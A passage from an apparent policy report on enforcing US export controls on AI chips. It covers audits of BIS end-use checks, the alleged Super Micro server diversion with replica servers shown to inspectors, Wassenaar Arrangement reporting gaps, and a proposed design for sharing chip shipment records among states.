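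That evidence is poor. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open, some of them years after BIS had approved them, and BIS had never carried out 23 of the 99. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total, or about $76,000 per check. These shipments were small by the standards of the AI chip trade, but BIS had selected each one because something about the goods or the buyer raised concern. The public version of the audit leaves out what the goods were, at BIS's request.

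For most of the other 76, the visit had taken place but nobody had closed the case. BIS gives its specialists ten days to submit a favourable result to a supervisor and five days for any other result. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. In five cases the specialists had not opened an investigative lead, and in 13 they had not put companies with unsatisfactory results on the internal watch list. BIS uses that list to flag licence applications for closer scrutiny, so officials could have considered new sales to those companies without seeing a warning.

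Managers at BIS learned of the backlog from the auditors. The bureau's case-management software cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether it is overdue. BIS says it will replace its computer systems and has no plans to add reminders to the existing software. A spreadsheet of due dates would have revealed the problem, since there were only 642 files over five years, or fewer than 130 a year.

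BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to have supervisors monitor each check until it closes and to report the status of all checks to the head of enforcement. It rejected their conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action" to enforce the controls, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and it attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration. Agents can catch smugglers without visiting a buyer, but the auditors replied that checks are still BIS's primary means of verifying that exported goods have not been diverted.

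### Checks related to Russia and Belarus

The Russia audit resembles the AI chip problem more closely. After February 2022, BIS denied licences for high-risk goods bound for Russia and Belarus, and its specialists concentrated on shipments that might reach them through other countries. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 676 end-use checks relating mainly to the two countries in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

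| Rating | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |

Inspectors found signs of violations in only 38 checks, or 5.6%, and another 94 ended without an answer. BIS counts both groups when it says that almost 20% of checks had a result other than favourable, which it presents as proof that checks work. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often exports are diverted in general, because BIS chose these shipments for being suspicious.

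More encouragingly, BIS almost tripled the number of checks between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and the share with unfavourable results rose from about 1% to 7%. If BIS had already been finding most of the violations, the extra checks should have found proportionately fewer. The rise may be partly because the strict controls on Russia began partway through fiscal year 2022, so there were more rules to break in 2023. Still, the results don't suggest that BIS had run out of sites worth visiting.

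#### Choosing the sites

The auditors interviewed all eight specialists who had selected the checks. Most did not say they used BIS's official targeting strategy, and one was unfamiliar with it. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded why they had chosen particular shipments. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

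Experienced specialists may have good instincts about which shipments to pursue, and a rigid formula could make BIS's choices predictable. But without a record of how specialists chose, BIS cannot find out whose instincts are good or learn from failures. If a company that BIS never visited turns out to have diverted thousands of chips, nobody can tell whether a specialist saw the shipment and dismissed it.

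Records of the visits were also incomplete. The auditors examined in detail all 132 checks with unfavourable or unverified results and 25 of the favourable ones. For 111 of these 157 checks, the shipping papers or other evidence were missing from BIS's central system. Specialists later produced documents for 79, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the inspector's report of the visit.

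#### What happened after a bad result

BIS had not opened the required investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. It is supposed to add companies from unverified checks to its watch list within days, but it did so promptly for only 26 of the 94 checks. It was late for 53 and had not done so for 15. One delay lasted 706 days. BIS blamed a heavy workload at the height of the new sanctions.

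BIS used the public Unverified List even less. It listed no companies after the 29 unverified checks in 2022, and listed companies after eight of the 65 in 2023. Listing is discretionary, but specialists told the auditors that they had not nominated companies after 19 of the checks when they should have. One of those companies did not respond to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer who looked for it recommended listing it, but BIS did not. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

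These quick measures matter because formal penalties take years. BIS opened 290 cases involving exports to Russia or Belarus during the period and had closed only seven by the time of the audit, too few for the auditors to judge how well it pursues violators. They note that a case generally takes four to five years, and an AI chip could do most of its useful work in that time. The watch list and the Unverified List will therefore usually be the only responses to a mismatch that are quick enough to protect the next shipment.

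The auditors had reported similar problems in 2020, including inconsistent selection of shipments and checks left open for years. BIS agreed then to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data into the system and gave little help with choosing shipments. BIS has now agreed to define a selection method, train its staff and make supervisors confirm that follow-up is complete.

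BIS refused, however, to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that the answer depends on the administration's priorities and on access to sites, and that a numerical target would encourage rushed inspections. Targets can have that effect, but the auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for end-use checks. Without some estimate of the number needed, neither BIS nor Congress can tell how far the present number falls short.

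### The staged inspection alleged in the Super Micro case

A check can reach the wrong conclusion even when it is timely, well chosen and properly recorded. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men connected with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, the warehouse held non-working replicas with copied labels.

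Inspectors must therefore test whether the machines work, are genuine, and are the ones the seller shipped. This is harder when the machines are in storage, because the cryptographic test of a chip needs a running server. Inspectors who find sealed boxes should choose some at random and have them unpacked and switched on, which may mean moving them to a site with enough power. They should also ask why a buyer is keeping such expensive equipment in a warehouse. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports an allegation that the defendants helped produce false leases to suggest that the company had enough data-centre space. Inspectors can easily check a lease by visiting the building it names.

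The timing of the Commerce visit is as troubling as the replicas. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, about seven months before the visit. Even an inspector who recognised the replicas at once would have been too late to keep those servers out of China.

BIS did pick this buyer for a check, so its targeting had some value. The public accounts do not include the officer's rating of the visit or show whether the officer was deceived. Security cameras recorded the alleged preparation of the replicas, so footage from before a visit can be more informative than anything an inspector sees during it.

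Much of this is still unproven. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, but it still attributes the details of the staged inspection to the indictment. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

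The co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the former sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang had not appeared in court as of October. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says an investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme.

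### High-performance computers in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, Congress required American officials to carry out a post-shipment verification of every high-performance computer exported since 18 November 1997 to China and other sensitive "tier 3" countries, whether or not the export had needed a licence. This was far more ambitious than today's policy of checking selected shipments.

The number of computers involved was modest compared with the number of AI chips. *Export Controls*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on the computer rules, counted 4,092 machines that the United States approved for export to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. GAO used the higher performance thresholds that applied by the time of the report.

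The Commerce Department fell far behind in verifying the computer exports that Congress had told it to check. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that 286 exports, nearly two-thirds of them to China, still awaited verification after the first year. Commerce had completed 104 verifications and rated all of them favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. If these two figures cover all the exports that required verification that year, Commerce had checked about 27% of them.

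The perfect score was also misleading because the 104 results left out a check that Commerce had not finished. According to GAO, this check had found that two computers might have been diverted to a military user. Suspicious cases take longer to resolve than clean ones, so results from completed checks tend to look too good. The same caution applies to BIS's recent results in China, where some of the open files contained unsatisfactory findings.

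GAO told the Senate in May 2000 that post-shipment visits were important for detecting and deterring physical diversion but, "as traditionally conducted", did not verify what the computers were used for (testimony available from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee). Remote access has since made computer use even harder to verify.

The reporting rule for such computers, § 743.2 of the EAR, is still in force. A similar rule for AI chips would help inspectors, because the exporter supplies the serial numbers and the inspector starts with a list that the buyer did not write. The rule, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, also covers later additions that make an exported computer faster.

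A universal inspection requirement would be harder to meet for AI chips than for the computers of the 1990s because there are far more chips. But the chips are more concentrated, so one visit to a large data centre can cover 10,000 of them through a sample, whereas the computers were spread across many small sites. Access was the more serious obstacle in the 1990s, and concentration does not solve that problem.

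### Getting permission to visit

A foreign buyer or its government can refuse an inspection. China did not permit any post-shipment verifications until June 1998, when its trade ministry and the U.S. Commerce Department signed a memorandum of understanding. U.S. law required a check of every computer, but some checks in China were still outstanding. According to Commerce, these concerned computers that had arrived before the memorandum was signed or exports that did not meet its requirements. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see the earlier computers.

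In April 2004 the two governments reached a broader End-Use Visit Understanding. BIS sends its requests to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. BIS gained a regular channel, but the ministry controlled the schedule. BIS later complained of long delays, during which exporters could keep selling to companies that BIS had been unable to check.

In October 2022, a memorandum by Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, set a timetable for restricting companies' access to American goods when their governments obstruct inspections. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS will start to add the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS will start to add it to the Entity List, which has much more severe effects.

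The new policy brought results quickly. In December 2022 BIS removed more than twenty Chinese companies from the Unverified List after checking them, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing visits. It removed another 27 Chinese companies from the Unverified List in August 2023. According to the China audit, approved verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 to 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the new policy. China also lifted its strict pandemic travel controls that winter, so the policy probably wasn't the only cause. The audit's figures also count checks that BIS approved, including 23 it never carried out.

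The policy can be hard on companies, because a firm can lose its suppliers even if it has no influence over its ministry. BIS would answer that it cannot vouch for a buyer it has never inspected, whoever is to blame. The threat of losing suppliers is also weak against a company that already has its chips and plans no further orders. It works best on established businesses that need a steady supply of American products, which are less likely to be smuggling fronts.

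Most of the AI chips in question are in countries with friendlier relations with Washington, whose governments may be readier to cooperate. But those governments will also want to protect investment and cloud customers' confidentiality. If a BIS officer asks to inspect racks that a local cloud company rents to banks and hospitals, that is a more intrusive request than asking to see one supercomputer.

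### Inspecting places nobody has declared

Even with full cooperation, inspectors can only ask to visit sites they know about. After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA moved to what it calls a state-level approach, in which it adapts its inspections to an assessment of the whole country. Avellar and Grunewald conclude from this that chip inspections should be part of a system that detects evasion instead of "simply confirming declared information".

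Each BIS end-use check starts with an individual export, so a data centre filled with servers that do not appear in BIS's records is unlikely to be selected. An assessment of a whole country would instead compare the number of chips that entered it with the number its known data centres could hold. If Malaysia had received 200,000 chips and inspectors could account for only 150,000, BIS would know to look for the rest, even without a suspicious shipment. It could then examine new electricity connections or large cooling systems. Malaysia would have to supply some of the import figures, because many of the chips would never have passed through the United States.

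### More capacity and better use of it

All this would be a lot of work for a small inspectorate. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS said that during fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. Two special agents based in the United States travelled to countries that those officers did not cover. BIS's system contained 2,988 end-use checks of all kinds for those two years. If the 11 officers and two agents had done all of them, each would have made about 115 a year, or more than two a week. That pace may be manageable when a check means finding one machine tool in a factory, but verifying dozens of chips in a large data centre will take much longer.

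Congress has since provided money to hire more export control officers, and the administration's request of $450 million for BIS in 2027 could pay for more staff and better computers. But more inspectors would not solve the problems the audits found, because specialists in Washington were already failing to process the results they had. If BIS doubled the number of visits without adding people to review them, the backlog would probably grow. Fixing the follow-up should also cost less than expanding inspections, because sending reminders and maintaining a watch list do not require overseas travel.

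#### Visiting the riskiest buyers first

BIS can also find more of the buyers who divert chips, without making more visits, by choosing sites better. Suppose 1,000 foreign buyers hold AI chips, 20 of them have diverted some, and BIS can make 100 visits a year. If it chooses sites at random, it will visit two of the 20 on average. Now suppose it can identify 200 risky buyers, perhaps because they are new companies with unusually large orders, and 16 of the 20 are in this group. If BIS makes all its visits within the group, it will visit eight of the 20 on average.

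The other 800 buyers would then face no inspections, and a smuggler who learned what BIS considers risky could try to look like one of them. BIS could guard against this by making 20 of the 100 visits at random among the 800. It would expect to reach about 6.5 culprits instead of eight, but every buyer would face some chance of inspection. The random visits would also test the risk criteria. If BIS found diversion as often in random visits as in targeted ones, it would know that its criteria were wrong. The specialists in the Russia audit kept no records of their reasoning, so BIS could not have tested their choices this way.

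Even the better strategy leaves more than half the culprits unvisited in a given year, so it will deter smuggling only if the companies BIS catches lose their access to chips.

#### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose expanding inspection capacity by letting BIS accredit private auditors, who could carry out most of the inspections in their proposal. No such system exists yet. BIS would set the standards, and the auditors would examine documents, visit sites and upload their reports to a BIS database. BIS could give the auditors secure access to export filings so that they would not have to rely on the audited company's own list of chips. It could also make an audit a condition of a licence, and the seller or buyer would then pay for the audit.

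The number of private auditors could grow with the chip trade, without Congress having to fund each new post. Auditors might also get in more easily, because a buyer can agree in its purchase contract to admit them and their visits may be less sensitive than those of American officials. A host government could still object, particularly if it regarded the auditors as working for the US government.

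The main objection is that auditors have a conflict of interest. When clients choose and pay for the audit, an auditor has a reason not to find too much, because a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. For example, according to NonPro Archive, the Super Micro indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor when the manufacturer's compliance team began asking questions about the South-East Asian buyer. Replicas were also allegedly on display for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, four months before the Commerce visit.

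Super Micro's earlier internal review also suggests that a narrow inquiry can establish little. In 2024, after its accounting firm EY resigned mid-audit, the company had a board member lead an investigation. Gerut reports that it examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already under way. The investigators may have been honest but looked at the wrong transactions.

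BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fund to which all exporters contribute, so that no company could shop for a lenient one. It could also rotate auditors between sites and withdraw accreditation from those who miss obvious problems. To identify them, BIS would have to send its own officers to some of the same sites soon afterwards and compare the results. Private audits would therefore still require government inspections, though perhaps only one for every ten or twenty audits.

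## What Wassenaar members tell each other about exports

BIS would need other governments' figures to estimate how many chips a country such as Malaysia has received. The closest existing model for sharing them is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members have exchanged information about exports of arms and dual-use goods since 1996.

### Purpose and members

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) recount that COCOM's 17 members decided in November 1993 to close it because its East-West focus had become outdated. Russia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995, and in July 1996 the 33 founding states agreed on the basic text, called the Initial Elements.

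The Wassenaar Arrangement's stated purpose is to promote "transparency and greater responsibility" in transfers of arms and dual-use goods, and so prevent build-ups of weapons that could destabilise a region. Members also undertake to try, through their national policies, to keep these goods from being diverted to such build-ups. The Initial Elements add that the Arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states and will not impede genuine civil trade. A policy aimed at one country, like much of the US policy on AI chips, therefore does not fit easily within the Arrangement.

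Wassenaar now has 42 members, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and Russia. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, nor any of the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that BIS added to its licensing list in November 2026. These governments do not receive members' notices and have no duty to send any. To join, a state must make or export arms or industrial equipment, maintain effective export controls and win the consent of every member.

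The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes the Arrangement and similar regimes as informal groups that work by consensus. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence and carries out its commitments through its own laws. A small secretariat in Vienna supports the members, but the Initial Elements give it no power to inspect and set no penalty for members that fail to report.

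### Three tiers of dual-use goods

Members agree to control everything on a Munitions List and a Dual-Use List, which in practice means requiring an export licence. In a footnote, Russia and Ukraine describe the Dual-Use List as a reference for selecting dual-use goods, which sounds like a weaker commitment.

Some goods on the Dual-Use List are also on a Sensitive List, and the most critical of those are on a Very Sensitive List. For other dual-use goods, members report only refused licences, as totals. For goods on the Sensitive List, they report each refusal separately and also give totals for the exports they allow. The same reporting rules apply to the Very Sensitive List, but members promise "extreme vigilance" in licensing the goods on it.

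### What members exchange

The broadest part of the exchange concerns risks. Members can describe how a non-member state acquires sensitive goods, including the companies, routes and networks involved, and they can report on weapons projects and known diversion. They also share views on regions that worry them. This information could be very useful to an investigator, but the Initial Elements only list possible topics and set no timetable for sharing it.

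The specific notices on dual-use goods follow a fixed pattern:

| Subject of the notice | Goods | Timing | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused licences | Dual-Use List | Twice a year, as totals | Exporting state, destination country, item, licences refused, units, reason |
| A refused licence | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | Exporting state, item, units, names and addresses of the buyer, intermediaries and end user, stated end use, reason |
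| Licences issued or transfers made | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Twice a year, as totals | Exporting state, item, units, destination country |
| Approval of a sale that another member refused | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 | No standard contents |

All these notices concern exports to non-members. Members report a refusal only if the reasons for it are relevant to the Arrangement's purposes, and each government judges that for itself.

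The individual denial notification is the most detailed of the four. Suppose that on 1 March South Korea refuses to license the sale of 500 sensitive microwave transistors to a trading company in Malaysia, because it suspects they are for a foreign army's radar. By 30 April it should tell the other 41 members who the company is, who was supposed to use the transistors and why it refused. If the company then applies in Switzerland, an official there can find the notice and look at the application more carefully.

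Switzerland may still approve the sale, because another member's refusal does not bind it. But if the transaction is "essentially identical" to one that another member refused in the past three years, Switzerland must tell all the other members about the approval. This rule is meant to discourage undercutting, in which one country's exporters win business that another country turned down for security reasons.

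Under these deadlines, a buyer refused by one member can get a licence from another before the second member learns of the refusal. If the company applies in Switzerland straight away and gets a licence on 15 April, South Korea may not yet have sent its notice. Switzerland then has until 14 June to report the approval, so South Korea could learn of it 105 days after its own refusal, when the transistors may already have left. The Initial Elements do not define "essentially identical", so if a sister company orders 400 transistors instead of 500, officials have to decide whether it is the same transaction.

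Members tell each other much less about the exports they allow. If the United States licenses sales of 800, 240 and 1,000 units of a sensitive item to three Malaysian companies, the half-yearly notice needs only one line, giving the item, the country and a total of 2,040. The standard notice does not include the buyers' names, the end use or serial numbers. Another member can ask for details of a particular transfer through diplomatic channels, but it must first know about the transfer.

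Everything members exchange is confidential, as are their discussions of it and any use they make of it. This probably makes governments more willing to name companies they suspect but cannot prosecute. It also prevents outsiders from knowing how promptly members report or whether a notice has ever stopped a sale.

### From an American exporter to the other members

The United States collects some of its figures under § 743.1 of the EAR. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in March 2026 covers exports of Sensitive List goods to non-members under certain licence exceptions, and exports to validated end users. Licence exceptions let a company export without applying for an individual licence. BIS presumably leaves out individually licensed exports because it already has records of them. Most exports of very sensitive goods are individually licensed. According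 to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an older BIS web page, the United States made these goods ineligible for several of the exceptions, apart from certain exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada.

Suppose an American company ships 25 sonar units on the Sensitive List to a buyer in Singapore in January and 15 to another buyer there in May, each time under one of these exceptions. It must report both exports to BIS by 1 August. Reports on exports from the second half of the year are due by the following 1 February. The company gives its name and address at the top of the page and, for each export, the item's classification, the number of units and the country of final destination.

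Information drops out at each step:

| Information | Exporter's files | Report to BIS | Standard notice to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and destination country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of units | Per shipment | Per shipment | Total only |
| Exporter's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buyer's name and address | Yes | No | No |
| Date of shipment | Yes | Only the half-year | Only the half-year |

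The notice BIS sends to other governments doesn't name the buyers, so BIS has to keep its own record of them. It could also ask the exporter, which must keep records, or look up the export filings. The other members learn at most that American companies sent 40 or more such units to Singapore.

For technology, unlike equipment, even the number of units is a poor measure of how much was exported. A company that sends technical data to a new recipient reports one unit, regardless of how much data it sends, and reports again only if the type or scope of the technology changes.

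Section 743.1 also excludes reexports. If the first buyer in Singapore sells ten of its sonar units to a company in Vietnam, nobody has to report the sale to BIS under this section. Singapore is not a Wassenaar member, so it has no duty to notify anyone either. The members' information exchange would show 40 units arriving in Singapore, but not the ten that later went to Vietnam.

The standard notices also leave out exports to other members, so an American company's shipment of sensitive goods to Poland isn't counted. If a Polish company later exports the goods to Kazakhstan, they may appear in Poland's total for that country, but the notices don't link them to the American exporter.

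BIS takes the figures for US reports on conventional arms from filings that exporters already make in the Automated Export System, so companies do not have to send a separate report. It could probably do the same for other goods exported from the United States.

### AI chips and the agreed lists

None of the notices for sensitive goods applies to AI chips. The United States controls these chips under entry 3A090, and computers and assemblies containing them under entry 4A090. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the entries BIS created in October 2022 for high-performance chips and related equipment are unilateral. It explains that American AI and semiconductor controls have focused on goods outside the multilateral lists.

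The US regulations contain a version of Wassenaar's Sensitive List, with descriptions taken directly from the original. In BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774—Sensitive List*, the electronics section includes certain microwave amplifiers and transistors, and the only entry in the computer section is for certain radiation-hardened computers. The list doesn't include 3A090 or 4A090, and both were still absent in August 2026 from CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774—Sensitive List*.

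The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not overlook this. In the October 2023 rule that redefined AI chips, it created ".z" paragraphs in nine other entries for products that also meet the AI chip thresholds. It amended the Sensitive List at the same time so that microwave devices in one of those paragraphs would stay on it. BIS therefore edited the list with AI chips in mind, but it could not make the chips Wassenaar goods by itself.

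The .z paragraphs overlap slightly with the agreed Dual-Use List, because some AI servers use strong encryption, which is on that list. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, puts products that meet both the encryption and the AI chip criteria in entry 5A002.z. If the United States refused a licence for 30 such servers for a reason relevant to the Arrangement, the refusal could appear in its half-yearly totals. Members would see it under the item number for encryption and would have no reason to connect it with chips unless the short description mentioned AI. Encryption products are not on the US version of the Sensitive List, so a member would not have to report the same servers if it approved the sale. Mass-market encryption products, which fall under a different entry with lighter controls, are unlikely to appear even among the refusals.

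If a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H200s and BIS refuses the licence, BIS has no duty under the 3A090 entry to tell Japan or the Netherlands. If BIS approves the licence, the chips do not have to appear in any Wassenaar total. The Initial Elements explicitly allow the United States to send notices beyond the agreed ones, but it does not have to, and the other members would not have to reciprocate.

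If Wassenaar members added AI chips to the Dual-Use List, they would have to control the chips and report refused licences, but only as totals and without naming buyers. To get reports of individual refusals and totals for approved exports, they would also have to agree to put the chips on the Sensitive List.

Even then, § 743.1 as written would cover only a small part of the trade. It would exclude a server sent to Japan, because Japan is a member, and a server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia, because that is a reexport. It would also exclude H200s sent to China under individual licences, although BIS would have the licence files. The clearest case it would cover is a shipment from the United States to a validated data centre in a non-member country. These data centres already report to BIS every six months, so the Wassenaar report would add almost nothing to what BIS knows.

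### Consensus and Russia

All 42 members must agree to every decision, including adding an item to a list, changing the reporting rules or admitting a new member. CSIS says that opportunities to add items typically come once a year, and that the process can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. That is slow for AI chips, since BIS introduced its first definition in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later, after American companies had begun selling China slightly weaker chips that the first version did not cover. If the United States had instead proposed the first definition to Wassenaar, members might have adopted it in late 2025, when it would have been two years out of date.

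Russia and Ukraine are both members, so since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, consensus has required two countries at war to agree. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary from its 2026 yearbook, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the control lists. A growing number of states, and the European Union, responded by adopting controls on items that members had proposed and discussed in the Arrangement. CSIS calls this informal effort to harmonise controls "Wassenaar minus one".

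The Wassenaar Arrangement still operates. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports that members held their first plenary since 2019 that year, after a break caused by the pandemic. They have met every year since. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The 2025 statement mentions no change concerning AI chips. The next plenary is due in December 2026, on the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary.

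Russia alone does not explain why AI chips are absent from the Wassenaar list. The United States chose to act alone in October 2022, and CSIS describes later coordination with the Netherlands and Japan as taking place outside the regimes. Many other members might also have objected to a worldwide licence requirement for a product their own companies wanted to buy. However, Russia's veto makes it very unlikely that members could add the chips now.

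Allies can control the same goods without Russia's consent, an approach called "Wassenaar minus one". The Netherlands, for example, used a national power under EU law to restrict chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Japan used a trade law from 1949 to restrict 23 types of such equipment. But because these goods are not on Wassenaar's agreed lists, members have no Wassenaar duty to report refusals or exports of them, and would have to agree separately to share that information.

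Standard notices go to every Wassenaar member, including Russia. If AI chips were on the Sensitive List, Russia would learn from each US refusal notice which buyer the United States suspected, what the buyer had claimed and why BIS had refused. Russia is itself a target of US chip controls, and a procurement network that saw those notices could replace the companies identified in them. According to the 2025 statement, members continued to exchange information on transfers, but the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether members have been sharing less since 2022.

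The notices cover only exports to non-members, so a member that refuses to license a shipment to Russia, which is also a member, has no duty to notify the others. Section 743.1 also still exempts exports to Russia from reporting. These gaps may matter little in practice, because Western sanctions block most such exports, but they show that the system is poorly suited to a member that others regard as a threat. The Initial Elements contain no procedure for expelling a member, and under the consensus rule Russia could presumably veto any attempt to create one.

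### Licensing decisions and the location of goods

The exchange is weak for verification because governments mostly report their own licensing decisions. A total based on licences stays the same if the seller delivers fewer chips than the licence allows or the buyer resells some of them. Members may report either licences issued or transfers made, so one state's total can include goods that were never shipped while another's excludes them.

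Reporting on conventional arms is somewhat better in this respect. Every six months, members exchange figures on deliveries of tanks, aircraft and other major weapons to non-members, including the quantity, the recipient state and usually the model. Governments can evidently agree to report deliveries when they consider the goods important enough. But these figures identify only the recipient country, not the user, and don't cover what happens to the weapons after they arrive.

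Wassenaar members do not report imports, so nobody can check exporting states' totals against importing states' figures either. Even if members did report imports, the most important figures for AI chips would still be missing, because Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore are outside the Arrangement. The current exchange therefore gives very little support to the fifth premise of the case for monitoring, that states share enough information for mismatches to show.

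Defenders of the Arrangement can reply that members created it to make states more open and more careful about what they sell, not to trace goods. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the secretariat, emphasised its control lists, which he called "a public good", and its 25 published sets of best practices and guidelines. Non-members are free to use both, and the Arrangement holds regular talks with 45 partner countries. Exporting companies and customs officers benefit when many countries describe a controlled product in the same words.

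The defence is mostly convincing. Governments could hardly compare their records without agreed descriptions, and a denial notification can stop a sale before the goods leave, which is better than finding them afterwards. But preventing diversion is also one of the Arrangement's stated purposes. Members have adopted guidelines on controlling reexports of conventional weapons, which suggests that they take later transfers seriously, although the standard notices provide no way to track those transfers.

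Denial notifications would also be less useful for AI chips than for most goods. They help most when several countries make similar products and a refused buyer can try another supplier. With AI chips, a sale from another country usually needs approval from the same regulator. If BIS refuses to let a Malaysian company buy H200s from California and the company turns to a distributor in Japan, the distributor needs a reexport licence from BIS, which already knows about the refusal. BIS lacks information about chips that have already been delivered, which Wassenaar notices don't provide.

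## What an exchange of chip records between states would require

An exchange would have to cover deliveries and what happens after them to reveal diverted AI chips, and Wassenaar notices leave this out. The information is spread across several states. The exporting state knows which chips it allowed to leave, customs officers in the next country can learn who collected them, and the host state can ask its data centres which chips they hold. When chips disappear along the way, each government's own records can look normal, so somebody has to compare them.

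### The records to share

The table sets out one possible design, with illustrative thresholds and deadlines. The consignee is the company listed as the receiver on the shipping papers.

| Record | Who sends it | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure: chip model, quantity, serial numbers, consignee, declared site | Exporting or transit state | One server, usually eight chips | 5 days |
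| Arrival: the same details | State of arrival | One server | 5 days |
| Installation: operator, address, serial numbers | Host state | 100 chips at a site | 30 days |
| Later sale or move, including within a country | State where the chips are | 100 chips per seller in a year | 30 days |
| Refused licence: buyer, intermediaries, reason | State that refuses | Any quantity | 5 days |
| Inspection result: serial numbers checked and missing | State that inspects | Any inspected site | 30 days, or 2 if chips are missing |

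Shipments have a low threshold because exporters already declare their goods to customs, and a higher one would encourage sellers to split orders. Counting resales over a whole year keeps resellers from avoiding the threshold in the same way. Wassenaar members can take 60 days to report that they refused a licence, and by then the buyer may have one from another state.

The states would exchange little data, since a list of 8,000 serial numbers with dates and company names fits in a file of a megabyte or two. Getting accurate entries is harder, because customs officers classify goods mainly for tariffs, and a tariff code for computers may not distinguish an AI server from an ordinary one. The exporting state should therefore send its departure notice directly to the state of arrival, so officers there know which crates to look for.

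### An example with three states

Suppose exporters in state A ship 8,000 H200s to two distributors in state B and declare that the chips are going on to data centres in state C. Customs in B records 8,000 chips coming in and 3,000 leaving for C. Data centres in C report 3,000.

Under Wassenaar-style reporting, A would tell the other members that it had exported 8,000 units to C. Neither B nor C would report imports, so nobody would see a mismatch.

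If all three states shared totals for imports, exports and data-centre stock, they would notice that 5,000 chips had entered B and not reached C. They would not know whether anything was wrong, because a data centre in B might have bought some of the chips lawfully and others might be in a warehouse, not yet shipped.

Shipment records would narrow the search. Say the first distributor, North, received 3,200 chips and sent 3,000 to C, while the second, South, received 4,800 and sent none. Officials in B visit both companies. They find 200 boxed chips at North and papers showing that South sold 1,000 to a local data centre, which has them and the necessary licence. The sum for B is then:

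8,000 received − 3,000 sent on − 1,000 installed − 200 in storage = 3,800 missing

These 3,800 chips have a combined TPP of about 60 million, five times the threshold in the American remote-access rule. The governments now know the chips' serial numbers and which company last had them, but investigators still have to find them.

Serial numbers can also reveal that chips are missing when the totals match. Suppose 400 of the serial numbers that C's data centres report belong to chips that arrived two years ago. The total is still 3,000, but 400 chips from the new delivery are missing.

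If B shares nothing, A and C can still see the gap of 5,000, because the exporters named C as the destination. But they cannot find out about South or the 1,200 chips that are lawfully in B. If the exporters had named B as the destination, as they might when selling to distributors there, A and C would not even see the gap, because A's record of 8,000 chips sent to B and C's record of 3,000 received from B would be consistent with 5,000 chips in use in B.

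| What the states share | What they learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar-style totals | A exported 8,000 | Any gap |
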